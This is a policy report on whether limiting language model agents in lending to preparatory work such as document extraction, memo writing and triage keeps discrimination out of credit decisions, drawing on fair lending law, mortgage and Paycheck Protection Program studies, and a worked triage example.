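# Whether Limiting AI Agents to Upstream Tasks Contains Discrimination in Credit Decisions

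## How lenders use language model agents before a credit decision

Lenders have begun to use language model agents to prepare loan applications for a decision. These agents use a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task in several steps with documents and software tools. An agent might open an applicant's bank statements, copy the salary payments, compare them with the income on the application form and write a note for the loan officer. Staff used to do nearly all of this by hand, and at many lenders they still do.

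Many lenders let agents prepare a credit application but not approve it, deny it or set its price. Those decisions are left to a person or an older scoring model, a statistical formula that uses past loans to predict whether a borrower will repay. This report calls that rule the upstream limit. The person or model still works from a file the agent prepared, so the agent could contribute to an unfair decision, even though barring it from refusing loans seems to protect against both discrimination and error.

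Agents limited to upstream tasks mostly do extraction, summarisation and triage. Extraction means copying facts such as income or employment dates from documents into structured fields. Summarisation means writing a shorter account of an application for someone to read. Triage means sorting applications by priority, route or need for further checks. The human reviewer is the loan officer or underwriter who reads the result and makes or recommends the decision.

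*The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market scan that draws on interviews across finance, warns that some firms use the word "agent" for assistants that offer advice or drafts but cannot act on their own. This loose usage makes adoption hard to measure, but it matters less for discrimination because assistants and agents can both shape what a reviewer reads.

### One application, stage by stage

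A mortgage lender's software may sort potential borrowers at the enquiry stage, before they apply. Rocket, one of the largest mortgage lenders in the United States, uses AI to steer its loan officers toward engaged, pre-screened clients. According to Zacks' *Rocket Companies' Business Model Explained*, this cut the time officers spend on prospecting from up to two hours a day to zero. The officers see the promising clients and have no particular reason to look for people the software left out.

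Applicants have to supply documents to support their applications. *Agentic AI and Banks*, from the trade news site PYMNTS, describes how an agent can help loan officers by collecting missing documents, checking them, spotting inconsistencies, asking for more and preparing the file for final review. Each request for another document also sorts applicants, since some files move on while others wait. The reviewer may not see a file until it is complete, so if the applicant gives up first, the case can end without review. "Incomplete application" and "unverifiable information" are among the nine standard reasons that American mortgage lenders report for denials, as listed in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026).

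Language model agents extract information during data entry. An American mortgage file contains a standardised profile of the borrower's income, assets and debts, which the underwriter has to reconcile with bank statements that have no standard format. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests seven language models on synthetic bank statements, using 47 questions narrowed down from those real users had asked a working mortgage chatbot. A typical question asks whether the payroll deposits match the employer named on the application, or which deposits count as large. The underwriter receives a yes or no, or a list of transactions or accounts.

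Those answers were often wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 80.8% on a score that gives partial credit for a partly correct list. On 36.7% of the questions that asked for a list of transactions, it included at least one that did not belong, and it never left out one that did. An underwriter who relied on it would therefore see too many large deposits or too many debts. Four of the nine authors work for Tidalwave, a mortgage software vendor that helped fund the study, though the result is unfavorable to this kind of product.

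The next task is summarising the case in a memo. According to Taktile, a vendor whose software drafts credit memos, a business lending memo combines customer details, financial analysis, ratios, warning signs, policy questions and supporting evidence. Consumer lenders use something shorter. *How retail banks can put agentic AI to work* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, recommends a design in which the agent takes in identity checks, sanctions screening, fraud signals and credit bureau data and produces a structured risk summary with a statement of confidence. The underlying documents may still be available, but the reviewer sees the summary first.

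In routing, an agent sends straightforward files for fast processing and unusual ones for closer review. McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, on corporate credit, describes an agentic system that would decide simple, low-risk cases instantly, while officers would step in selectively on intermediate cases and the hardest would stay mostly manual. The agent would then no longer be limited to upstream tasks in the simple cases, and its sorting could determine which applicants get a human reviewer at all.

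Underwriting is the assessment of whether the borrower can and will repay. In BCG's design, the bank's traditional models still do this, covering credit risk, affordability and compliance with policy. Quick and colleagues describe the same mixture, with agents for discrete tasks, predictive models for the main assessment, and staff for final decisions and monitoring. They add that firms vary a good deal in how they combine them. The agent can still affect a scoring model's result. If it copies the applicant's income into the wrong field, the model will calculate the score from the wrong income.

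Then someone, or the scoring model, decides. This is the one stage that the upstream limit closes to agents.

Lenders can also use language models immediately after a credit decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that turns an applicant down to send a notice with the specific reasons. FinRegLab's *From Innovation to Impact* (2026) reports from an industry symposium that Affirm, which offers instalment loans to shoppers, uses generative AI to write these notices in more natural language and can tune them to match the customer's tone. Even if AI writes the notice, the lender must still identify the reasons. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, told Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, "You can't just say 'The AI said so.'" He was talking about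 underwriting tools, but a reviewer who refuses a loan based on an agent's memo has a similar problem.

### What lenders have put into use

The American Bankers Association surveyed banks and interviewed community bank leaders. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026) reports that banks are prioritizing low-risk uses of AI that support human judgment, such as document review, over customer-facing uses or "autonomous decisioning". These banks are still at an early stage with generative AI and control it tightly.

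Speakers at FinRegLab's November 2025 symposium also stressed keeping humans in the loop, for final decisions "or monitoring". Monitoring is much weaker, because someone monitoring a system may watch its error rates and alerts without reading any particular applicant's file. Two lenders can therefore both promise a human in the loop and mean quite different things.

Little other public information is available. Surveys tend to group language models with older machine learning, and much of the detailed description comes from consultancies and vendors with a commercial interest. One of them, BRG's *AI in Financial Institutions Report 2026* (2026), lists application triage, routing and "preapproval decisions" as examples of a single use of AI, which suggests that the line between preparing and deciding is less firm in practice than in policy statements. Only half of its respondents thought their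 AI policies were fully equipped to manage risk as regulation changes. Sexton, citing a June 2026 Reuters report, writes that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, now ask banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending and explain what human oversight exists. The examiners rely on existing rules, including model risk guidance, under which banks validate and monitor their models. Examiners will probably learn more than is now public, but banks' answers to them are generally confidential.

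For credit cards and small personal loans, a scoring model often decides applications in seconds without an underwriter's review. An agent can then influence the decision through the data the scoring model uses. Besides using generative AI for its denial notices, Affirm uses it to develop underwriting metrics from data that track a customer over time, according to FinRegLab. The language model need not approve or refuse anyone, but it helps determine which metrics the decision depends on.

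The figures for mortgage lenders are better, though still limited. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage lenders take one step forward, two back in AI use* reports that an earlier Fannie Mae survey found 22% of lenders in limited or trial use of AI, up from 13%. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of 38% of lenders for 2024, with 63% of those adopters relying on outside vendors for work such as document classification, underwriting and risk scoring. The two adoption figures probably do not measure the same thing, and neither isolates language model agents. Inman's *Mortgage lenders are turning to AI to play in the big leagues* (2025) reports that when Fannie Mae asked 240 senior mortgage executives about their priorities in May 2025, 37% ranked streamlining business processes first or second. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* described agents that move deeper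 into the mortgage process and cut application times.

The Mortgage Bankers Association supports human-in-the-loop oversight in a white paper, according to *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026). Fannie Mae has gone further by setting requirements for the lenders whose home loans it buys. Its *Lender Letter (LL-2026-04)* (2026), in force since August, requires them to have written policies for any AI they use in originating those loans, hold vendors to standards at least as protective, and disclose on request what AI they use and why. These requirements apply both to AI that prepares a loan file and to AI that decides on it.

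Rocket launched AI-powered pre-approval letters for home buyers in February 2026, and "agentic" pre-approvals now make up 10% of all its pre-approvals, according to Zacks. A pre-approval tells the buyer and seller roughly how much the lender expects to lend, subject to later checks. It is not a loan approval, so a lender could let an agent issue one and still truthfully say that no agent approves loans. But a buyer without a letter may struggle to get an offer taken seriously. The official commentary on ECOA's rules also counts a request for pre-approval as an application once the lender has evaluated the person, decided to decline and told them so.

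Small-business loans involve more reading and writing than consumer loans, which makes them well suited to agents that draft memos. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some banks now use AI both to score business borrowers and to write first drafts of the memos, and that many have not revised their internal policies to match. Under the usual upstream limit, as Taktile states it, agents prepare and route the work, and the underwriter remains responsible for judgment.

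Some systems go beyond organizing the applicant's file and suggest a decision to the underwriter, who still makes the final one. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a prototype of this kind for small-business loans. Its developers tested it with five small language models on about 8,400 financial statement reports. Three human experts then assessed the models' decisions and explanations on 70 samples.

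The fullest account from a named bank concerns much larger borrowers. Marcus Chromik, chief risk officer of Deutsche Bank, told McKinsey that agents there help draft credit analyses so that credit officers can spend their time where their judgment matters. At another institution, which McKinsey does not name, a group of agents drafts financial-risk assessments of corporate clients and flags missing information and departures from policy. The credit officer must review and edit the draft before it becomes final. The system halved the time an analysis takes. That saving does not establish whether officers still read the underlying accounts as closely as when they wrote the analysis themselves, which matters for a small firm whose owner's name and address appear throughout the file.

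### What counts as discrimination

ECOA dates from 1974 and applies to both consumer and business credit. It bars lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including home loans. It omits marital status and age but adds disability and familial status, which mainly means having children at home. Mortgage lenders must comply with both laws.

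Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, with or without hostility. An agent that asked for extra proof of income whenever an applicant had a foreign-sounding name might be an example. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. Suppose an agent sends every applicant with irregular income to a slower queue, and one ethnic group has irregular income more often. That group will wait longer on average even though the agent never considered ethnicity, and the lender may have to show that the practice serves a real business need. A 2026 change to federal credit rules affected how far they still recognise disparate impact.

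A proxy, which falls between the two, is a neutral item of information that correlates with a protected characteristic. Neighbourhood is the classic example in American lending because so many neighbourhoods are segregated. Deleting race from a file therefore does not remove all information about race. A language model may be especially good at inferring it from a surname, a church donation on a bank statement or the name of a college.

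Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the output omits. An underwriter might repeat a wrong income figure from a memo, or might never look for a second job that the memo left out. The omission is harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Analysts often measure a gap between groups with the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate of the most favoured group. If a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 48% from another, the ratio is 48 ÷ 60 = 0.80. That is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their guidelines on hiring tests. Under the rule, the agencies would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as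 evidence of adverse impact. It was a rule of thumb for deciding which tests deserved a closer look. People who audit lending models often borrow it, although neither ECOA nor the Fair Housing Act contains it.

The four-fifths rule, which comes from employment law, fits lending poorly. In 2023 lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to federal data cited by Agarwal and colleagues. If every application that was not denied counts as a favourable outcome, the impact ratio is 83.4 ÷ 94.2, or about 0.89, which is above the rule's 0.8 threshold. Yet lenders denied Black applicants nearly three times as often. When most applicants avoid denial, even a large relative gap in denial rates has only a small effect on the ratio. These rates do not account for differences in income or credit history, but earlier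 research that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that disparities remained after controlling for credit score, income, debt and loan size.

A lender can also compute the ratio for steps before final approval, such as the share of each group that an agent sends to the fast lane or the share that gets through without a request for more documents. If 50% of one group and 35% of another reach the fast lane, the ratio at that stage is 0.70. A lender that tests only its approvals will miss this disparity.

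### The question

If a lender limits agents strictly to upstream tasks, so that no agent approves, denies or prices a loan, can group differences still enter the outcome through the agents' work?

The clearest test for disparate treatment uses a counterfactual pair, two versions of one application that differ only in a protected characteristic or its proxy. The agent processes both versions. The applicant ends up worse off only if the agent's outputs differ in a way that bears on the loan and that difference survives the human reviewer or the scoring model. If either condition fails, limiting the agent to upstream tasks has contained discrimination in approval and pricing in that case. Delay and extra paperwork can still harm applicants before any decision, and an applicant who withdraws never reaches the reviewer who might have corrected the problem.

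Disparate impact needs another test, because an agent could treat every such pair identically and still do worse with documents that one group submits more often, such as pay records from several part-time jobs. Only a comparison of real outcomes across groups would reveal this. Those outcomes also need to be compared with outcomes from before the lender used the agent, because American mortgage lending already had wide racial gaps, and the loan officers who used to write the summaries had prejudices too. An agent might introduce a new disparity and still reduce the total.

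## The case that agents kept from approving loans do little discriminatory harm

Many bankers treat an agent that prepares loan files as a low-risk use of AI. They seldom explain why, but their reasoning is that serious discrimination happens when a lender refuses an applicant or charges too much, and an agent that can do neither has little opportunity to cause it. The banks in the American Bankers Association's survey seem to have reasoned this way when they put document review ahead of "autonomous decisioning". The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task from its high-risk rules, though not systems that profile people.

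Trade associations make this case mostly in letters about regulation. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, urged the White House to have regulators match their scrutiny to the risk of each AI tool. It complained that banks must document and validate even their lowest-risk models before using them, while competitors without a bank charter face less scrutiny. The American Bankers Association told the same White House office that existing supervision already covers model governance and fair lending, according to FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*. America's Credit Unions, whose members use AI for "underwriting assistance" among other things, asked senators for a balanced approach, according to CU Times' *Why Credit Unions Want a Risk-Based Approach to AI Regulation* (2026).

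Some supervisors sympathise. The Consumer Bankers Association quotes Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, as wanting an "attitudinal and cultural change" in how examiners understand the safe use of AI. It also quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as urging banks and regulators to give up "an overly cautious mindset".

Gould and Bowman spoke about AI in banking generally, and the Consumer Bankers Association did not discuss fair lending in its letter, so a defender of the upstream limit has to supply the argument about discrimination. The strongest case combines four points: reviewers can check extracted data against the documents, an accountable person or a validated score still determines the decision, lenders can correct mistakes before anyone is hurt, and the staff who would otherwise do the work have biases of their own.

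### Checking the agent's work

When an agent copies an applicant's income from a payslip, anyone can check the figure against the payslip in the file. A refusal is much harder to check, because nobody can look up whether the applicant would have repaid.

This also makes extraction unusually easy to test for group differences. A lender could take several hundred finished files, have staff copy out the same fields by hand, and compare the agent's error rates across groups. Researchers who study loan denials have to account for differences in risk between groups, but the lender would not need to, because the correct income figure in a file is the same whatever the applicant's race. Software can also do some of the routine checking, such as flagging a stated salary that does not match the deposits.

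The argument holds only if someone makes these comparisons often enough to catch the errors, and if the errors they miss don't harm one group more than others. There may be many errors to catch. In the test by Toles and colleagues, even the best model often listed transactions that did not belong.

The argument is weaker for summarisation and triage. A credit memo can emphasise an overdraft and omit the hospital bill that caused it, even if every sentence in the memo is true. In triage, a reviewer looking at one file has no source document against which to check its place in the queue, though the lender can still compare how long each group waits.

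### The decision stays with a person or a score

If an agent's memo is slightly colder in tone about one applicant, that can affect the decision only by swaying a named underwriter, who applies the same credit policy to everyone. A validated scoring model does not use the memo's tone as an input.

American mortgage lending partly supports this argument, because lenders already separate preparing an application from deciding on it. A loan officer helps the borrower assemble the documents. The application then goes through an automated underwriting system, which applies the guidelines of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a federal housing agency and cannot use race or neighbourhood. A separate underwriter receives the documents.

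*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined confidential federal data on applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Once the researchers accounted for credit scores, debts, the size of the loan relative to the home's value and the automated recommendation, the denial rate was still about 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants, and about 1 point higher for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of the early 1990s had found gaps of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

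Even the small remaining gap may overstate the discrimination. The lenders that were strictest with White applicants also had the largest unexplained racial gaps, while the most lenient had almost none. Bhutta and colleagues take this as a sign that lenders were responding to risks missing from the data, such as low savings. The journal version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), keeps the estimate of 1 to 2 points.

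Such a study relies on the income the lender recorded. If loan officers had understated minority applicants' incomes, those applicants would look poorer in the data than they were, and the resulting denials would look justified. Bhutta and colleagues looked for this with survey data and found no clear evidence of it, which is reassuring about the preparatory work people did in those years. But they also found that lenders often explained the excess denials by citing "verification" or an "incomplete application", which are problems with the paperwork. Minority borrowers who got a mortgage also received worse service on measures such as whether the loan closed on time.

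The argument holds only if the decision-maker has information besides the agent's version of the file and uses it. An underwriter who reads only the agent's memo is accountable for the decision but poorly placed to correct it. A validated scoring model has the same problem, because validation shows that the formula predicts repayment across many loans but provides little evidence about whether a particular applicant's income was entered in the right field.

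### Correcting mistakes in time

An agent's mistake does no harm outside the bank until somebody acts on it. Before then, staff can correct a wrong figure, rewrite a memo or move a file out of the slow queue. A refusal is harder to take back, because by the time the lender admits the error the applicant may have lost the house. Applicants can also catch some mistakes. Someone who earns plenty has grounds to complain if a denial notice lists insufficient income as the reason.

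This works only if the lender discovers the mistake while the applicant is still waiting, and if the wait does the applicant little harm. The Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's loan scheme for small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, is an extreme case of harmful delay. Lending began on April 3, 2020, and the first $349 billion ran out on April 16. A bank that left a firm's application at the back of its queue until then had not refused it, but the firm got nothing from that round. Ordinary credit does not run out like this, but a home buyer can still lose a house to a faster buyer, and a firm short of cash may not survive a long review.

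### The staff whom agents replace

If an agent does not read the bank statements, a loan officer or a processor will, and that person can see the applicant's name and address and perhaps a photograph. The useful comparison is therefore between the agent and that person.

The Paycheck Protection Program supplies the best evidence for this argument. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied how lending to Black-owned businesses varied with the automation of loan processing. The program removed credit risk, the usual explanation for racial gaps in lending, because the government guaranteed every loan in full. The government also fixed the amount at 2.5 times a firm's monthly payroll and paid private lenders a fee for each loan. But applications far exceeded what lenders could handle, so they had to choose whom to serve first.

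Howell and colleagues inferred the race of the owners behind 4.2 million loans from names and locations, and found similar results among the smaller group of owners who had stated their race. Black-owned firms received 3.3% of the loans from small banks, 6.2% of those from the four largest banks, and 26.5% of those from fintech lenders, which work mostly online and automate heavily. Much of this difference reflects the kinds of firms involved. Black-owned firms were about 40 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from a fintech, but the gap fell to 12 points when the researchers compared firms of the same type, in the same zip code and industry, with loans of similar size approved in the same week.

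Fintechs and small banks differ in many ways besides automation, so a comparison within banks is more persuasive. Twenty small and medium-sized banks outsourced their loan processing to software companies during the scheme. One of these companies, Biz2Credit, processed the tax filings and business documents, ran fraud checks, applied the eligibility rules, made a decision and sent the file back for the bank to issue the loan. Customers kept using the same bank website.

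At the average automating bank, the share of loans going to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% to 12%. Some of this rise might have happened anyway, because more Black-owned firms obtained loans later in the scheme. Howell and colleagues therefore compared it with the change over the same period at 3,941 banks that did not automate. On this comparison, automation raised the share by 6 percentage points, or by 4.3 after they accounted for the firms' size, location and type, which is still nearly enough to double the starting share. The two sets of banks had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the software caused the change.

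Howell and colleagues offer three reasons. First, automation made small loans worth processing. A lender earned a fee of about $1,200 on a loan of the average size for a Black-owned firm ($24,315) and about $5,500 on one of the average size for a White-owned firm ($110,317), so a bank short of staff had an obvious incentive to start with the larger loan. Second, online lending reached areas with few bank branches. Third, automation gave staff less say, including over which applications to process first. Choosing that order is triage, so the study is relevant to upstream work as well as to decisions.

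To test whether prejudice played a part, the researchers used six local measures of hostility to Black people or of segregation, including racist Google searches and tests of implicit bias. Automation had a larger effect where these measures were higher, but the relationship was statistically significant for only four of the six. *Racial Disparities in the Paycheck Protection Program* (Chernenko and Scharfstein, 2024) found a similar pattern among restaurants. In counties with more racial bias, Black-owned restaurants were less likely to get a bank loan, and turning to other lenders did not fully make up the difference.

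The study relies on only twenty banks. The researchers also calculate their margins of error as if each zip code were a separate trial, but the change happened at the banks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. One author worked for Ocrolus, which digitises financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.

### Whether automation made approvals fairer

The studies disagree about why Black-owned firms did better with automated lenders. Howell and colleagues obtained about 280,000 applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that forwarded each one to banks, fintechs or both. Applicants could not choose the lender, and the routing was close to random among firms of similar size and location. At fintechs, Black-owned firms were as likely as similar firms to get a loan. When sent to a conventional lender, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from that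 lender and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan at all.

Chernenko, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Applications or Approvals*. They used a Federal Reserve survey of more than 15,000 small businesses that recorded the owner's race and where each firm had applied for credit. Black-owned firms were 7.4 percentage points less likely than similar White-owned firms to be approved at banks and 8.4 points less likely at fintechs. Fintechs lent more to Black-owned firms because more of those firms applied to them.

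The two results may be compatible. Lendio screened its applications for completeness before sending them on, so Howell and colleagues were comparing firms that had already completed their paperwork. Chernenko and colleagues argue that the paperwork was a large part of the problem. Among firms that did not apply, Black owners were more likely to say the process was too confusing. Fintechs processed complete applications quickly but had few staff to help people fill them out.

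This does not overturn the finding about the twenty banks, where customers saw the same website before and after. But it matters for language model agents, because lenders now use them to gather documents. An agent might do what the fintechs of 2020 could not if it patiently explained, in the owner's own language, which tax form was missing, but simply sending another request would not help the applicant.

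### Fintech and traditional mortgage lenders

Comparing fintechs with other mortgage lenders gives less support to the idea that automation is fairer. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared the interest rates of borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. Black and Latino borrowers paid more, by an estimated total of over $450 million a year. For loans sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the gap was similar at fintechs and other lenders. For loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which mainly serves borrowers with small down payments, the gap was smaller at fintechs, but only for loans issued between 2009 and 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

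People who cite this research sometimes use stronger claims from an earlier version. That working paper, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), found 40% less discrimination in pricing at fintechs and none in their approvals. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, NBER's summary of that version, reports a rejection rate about 6% higher for minority applicants at in-person lenders and no difference at algorithmic ones. The published abstract contains neither claim. Bhutta and colleagues point out that the Bartlett team's estimates of denial gaps did not account for credit scores, and they found no clear sign in their own data that fintechs treated applicants more equally.

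The strength of the human-bias argument therefore depends on the market. If unexplained gaps in mortgage approvals are only a percentage point or two, replacing the people who prepare the files cannot narrow the gaps much, and a biased agent could easily widen them. Approval gaps in the Paycheck Protection Program suggest that small-business lending may leave more room for improvement, though the program was an unusual kind of lending.

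### From fixed rules to language models

In the Paycheck Protection study, Biz2Credit's software handled both the preparation and the decision, so the twenty banks show what can happen when a lender takes people out of nearly the whole process. The upstream limit keeps a person at the end of it. An agent doing the triage might deliver much of the same benefit if loan officers' prejudice mainly affected the order in which they processed files, but the limit would preserve the problem if prejudice mainly affected whom they approved. The study cannot separate these two effects. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a human decision-maker is a safeguard, since Howell and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to giving people less discretion.

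The software was different too. It had to establish a firm's payroll, check eligibility under federal rules and multiply by 2.5. Some fintechs had tools that could read handwritten payslips, but the result was still a number that went into a fixed formula. Two firms with the same payroll qualified for the same loan regardless of their owners' names. A language model takes in the owner's name along with everything else and writes a description, and no programmed rule keeps the name from affecting it.

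None of this research involved language model agents. The scheme closed in May 2021, and the mortgage data end in 2019. Howell and colleagues are cautious about assuming that their effect would be the same size in other kinds of lending. Discrimination cost banks almost nothing in 2020 because another equally profitable application was always waiting, whereas in a normal market a bank that turned away good customers would lose money. On the other hand, small banks usually do more business face to face than they did during the pandemic, which gives their staff more chances to act on prejudice.

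The human-bias argument supports the upstream limit only if agents treat groups more evenly than the staff who now do the same tasks, and the improvement carries through to the underwriter's decision. A lender could test this by giving the same applications to an agent and to its loan processors, then having underwriters decide from each version of the file without knowing who prepared it.

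## The case that preparatory work carries bias into the decision

An underwriter can apply the same standards to two loan files and still treat the applicants unequally if whoever prepared the files described one applicant less favourably. The case against the upstream limit rests on this possibility, because the underwriter or scoring model that makes the decision relies mainly on the agent's work for information about the applicant.

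*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) explains the problem with an invented medical example. A nurse writes down each patient's family history of cancer, and a doctor uses the notes to decide whether to recommend screening. One economist tests the doctor with identical notes for Black and White patients and finds that she slightly favours the Black patients. A second economist has patients give identical answers but lets the nurse write the notes. He finds that White patients get more recommendations, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language. Both economists measured correctly, but the first one's test could not detect the nurse's bias because it replaced the nurse's notes. A lender that tests its underwriters with identical files for Black and White applicants would likewise miss any bias in how the files are prepared.

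Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which hiring managers rated résumés for entry-level jobs. When résumés with typically Black and typically White names showed the same pattern of work experience, the managers rated them about equally. The researchers then gave some Black-named résumés the thinner experience that discrimination by earlier employers would have produced. Managers rated these about 0.2 standard deviations below the White-named ones, even though they knew where the difference came from. The comparison with lending is imperfect. Thin experience may make someone a less useful employee, whereas an income figure that an agent copied wrongly is false, and the lender has good reason to correct it once somebody notices.

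### Four routes from the agent to the outcome

A wrong or missing field can change a score. Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month from one job and $1,000 from another, and pays $2,000 a month on debts, which is 40% of her income. If the agent misses the second job, the file shows 50%, and a lender with a limit of 45% turns her down. The scoring model applied its formula correctly, and the denial notice gives an ordinary reason. This error will produce a gap in denial rates between groups if second jobs are more common in one group.

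Missing paperwork also leads to denials. The Minneapolis Fed's *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities* reports that lenders cited an incomplete application in 24.1% of denials for Asian applicants and 21.5% for White applicants. The three most common reasons for Black applicants were instead credit history, insufficient collateral and debt-to-income ratio. But if an agent missed some of an applicant's income, a resulting denial would be recorded under debt-to-income ratio.

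Lenders may also correct errors for some applicants and not others. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a 2009 manual for federal bank examiners, gives the example of a couple whose credit report shows a court judgment against them. The lender talks to them, learns that the court has cancelled the judgment, and makes the loan. It then refuses a minority couple over similar adverse information without giving them a chance to discuss it. An agent could cause the same inequality by asking one applicant to explain a problem and merely reporting it for another.

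A summary can change the emphasis. From the same bank statements, an agent could accurately write that income averaged $6,200 a month, or that it fell below $5,000 in three months out of twelve. In later work on hiring in science and engineering, Bohren and colleagues found that differences in the language of recommendation letters for men and women can carry over into hiring. In lending, the examiners' manual suggests that this would matter most for applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because the lender has more discretion over them. A less enthusiastic memo could change the decision for these applicants, while a very strong applicant would probably get the loan anyway.

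Triage can change which applications get read, when, and with how much suspicion. Timing matters because loan officers have limited capacity. *Barriers to Reentry*, a study of mortgage delays, relies on the fact that an application is more likely to run late if its loan officer already has many open files. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated hiring committees of language model agents, suspicion can differ even when final outcomes look balanced. In lending, suspicion usually takes the form of another request for documents.

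Delay and repeated requests can make applicants give up, and then the lender never records a denial. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) analysed more than 37 million American applications from 2018 to 2024. After accounting for applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood characteristics, it found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than White borrowers to have an incomplete application and 13% more likely to withdraw. The gap in denials was larger, at 78%. Black applicants were also more likely to withdraw when they applied to small lenders, which may have fewer staff to help.

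Black borrowers also wait longer. Wei and Zhao found this in *Racial Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2022), using data from before the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Society for Financial Studies, the gap grew when Wei and Zhao compared applicants at the same lender, so Black borrowers' choice of slower lenders cannot explain it. The Philadelphia Fed's *Do Mortgage Borrowing Experiences Differ by Race and Ethnicity* (2025) analyses the National Survey of Mortgage Originations, which covers people who took out mortgages from 2013 to 2021. Compared with similar White borrowers, Black borrowers were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have to redo paperwork because of processing delays and nearly 8 points more likely to have their closing date postponed. For conventional home purchase loans, the gap in postponed closings was about 20 points. The survey data did not allow comparisons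 between borrowers at the same lender, and they excluded everyone who gave up before getting a loan.

These gaps show that the stage lenders are now handing to agents already loses Black applicants more often than White ones. They arose in processes run mostly by people and older software, so they are not evidence against language model agents.

Withdrawals can also make a lender's figures look better than they should. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 10 from group A and 20 from group B withdraw because of requests for documents. The lender approves 80% of those who remain in each group. Group A gets 72 loans and group B gets 64, but the lender denies 18 people from group A and only 16 from group B. Anyone who looks only at denials will think group B did slightly better. The warning signs in the examiners' manual include a much higher share of withdrawn or incomplete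 applications from a protected group and large differences in processing times.

### A worked example of triage

Suppose an agent sorts applications from two equally creditworthy groups. It sends 80% of group A and 70% of group B to a fast track, and the rest to a slow track. Reviewers approve 75% of fast-track files and 50% of slow-track files in both groups.

Reviewers approve 75% of fast-track files and 50% of slow-track files from both groups. Group A has 80% of its files on the fast track, so its overall approval rate is 70%. Group B has only 70% of its files there, so its rate is 67.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points lower. If nobody reads the slow-track files, approvals fall to 60% for group A and 52.5% for group B, and the gap triples to 7.5 points.

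The same arithmetic gives a general formula. Let F be the approval rate on the fast track and S the approval rate on the slow track. If a share *a* of group A goes to the fast track, the group's approval rate is *a*F + (1 − *a*)S, or S + *a*(F − S). If the share for group B is *b*, its approval rate is S + *b*(F − S). The difference between the two groups' approval rates is (*a* − *b*)(F − S), which is 10% × 25 points in the example.

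Reviewers may notice some of the mistakes. In every 100 files from group B, 10 are on the slow track only because the agent treated the groups differently. If reviewers move a share *r* of these misrouted files back to the fast track, the difference between the groups shrinks to (1 − *r*)(*a* − *b*). The whole formula is then:

outcome gap = (difference in fast-track rates) × (1 − share of misrouted files the reviewer restores) × (difference in approval rates between tracks)

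The table applies it to the same two groups under different assumptions about the slow track.

| What happens on the slow track | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve 50% and restore no misrouted files | 70% | 67.5% | 2.5 points |
| Reviewers approve 50% and restore half the misrouted files | 70% | 68.75% | 1.25 points |
| Nobody reads the files | 60% | 52.5% | 7.5 points |
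| Reviewers approve 75%, as on the fast track | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Reviewers help applicants fix problems and approve 85% | 77% | 78% | −1 point |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, the gap disappears if any one of them is zero. This happens if the agent sends equal shares of both groups to the fast track, reviewers restore every misrouted file, or an applicant has the same chance on either track. The upstream limit does not guarantee any of these. It keeps a reviewer or a scoring model in charge of the decision but does not change how the agent sorts files. To bring the 2.5-point gap below 1 point, reviewers would have to restore more than 60% of the misrouted files. If nobody opens the slow-track files, reviewers cannot restore any of them, and the difference between the tracks is also at its largest.

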